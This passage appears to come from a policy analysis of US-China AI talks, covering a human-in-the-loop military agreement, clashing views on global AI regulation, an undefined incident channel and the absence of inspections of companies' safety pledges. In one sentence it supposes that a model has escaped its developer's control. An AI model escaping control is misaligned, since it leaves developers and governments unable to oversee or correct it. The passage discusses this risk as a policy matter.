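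The talks are a long way from that. The agreement Bessent highlighted after Shenzhen was about keeping humans involved in military decisions. During the same visit, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements don't specify who will staff the incident channel or what will happen after a warning. China would also have to choose an institute with enough expertise and authority to work with CAISI.

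None of the announcements mentions checking a company's voluntary pledges. The US government might learn through an incident channel that a Chinese model had escaped its developer's control, but not whether the developer had set a threshold beforehand or ignored one. Somebody would still need to see the company's records to find that out, and neither government has offered to let the other's inspectors in.
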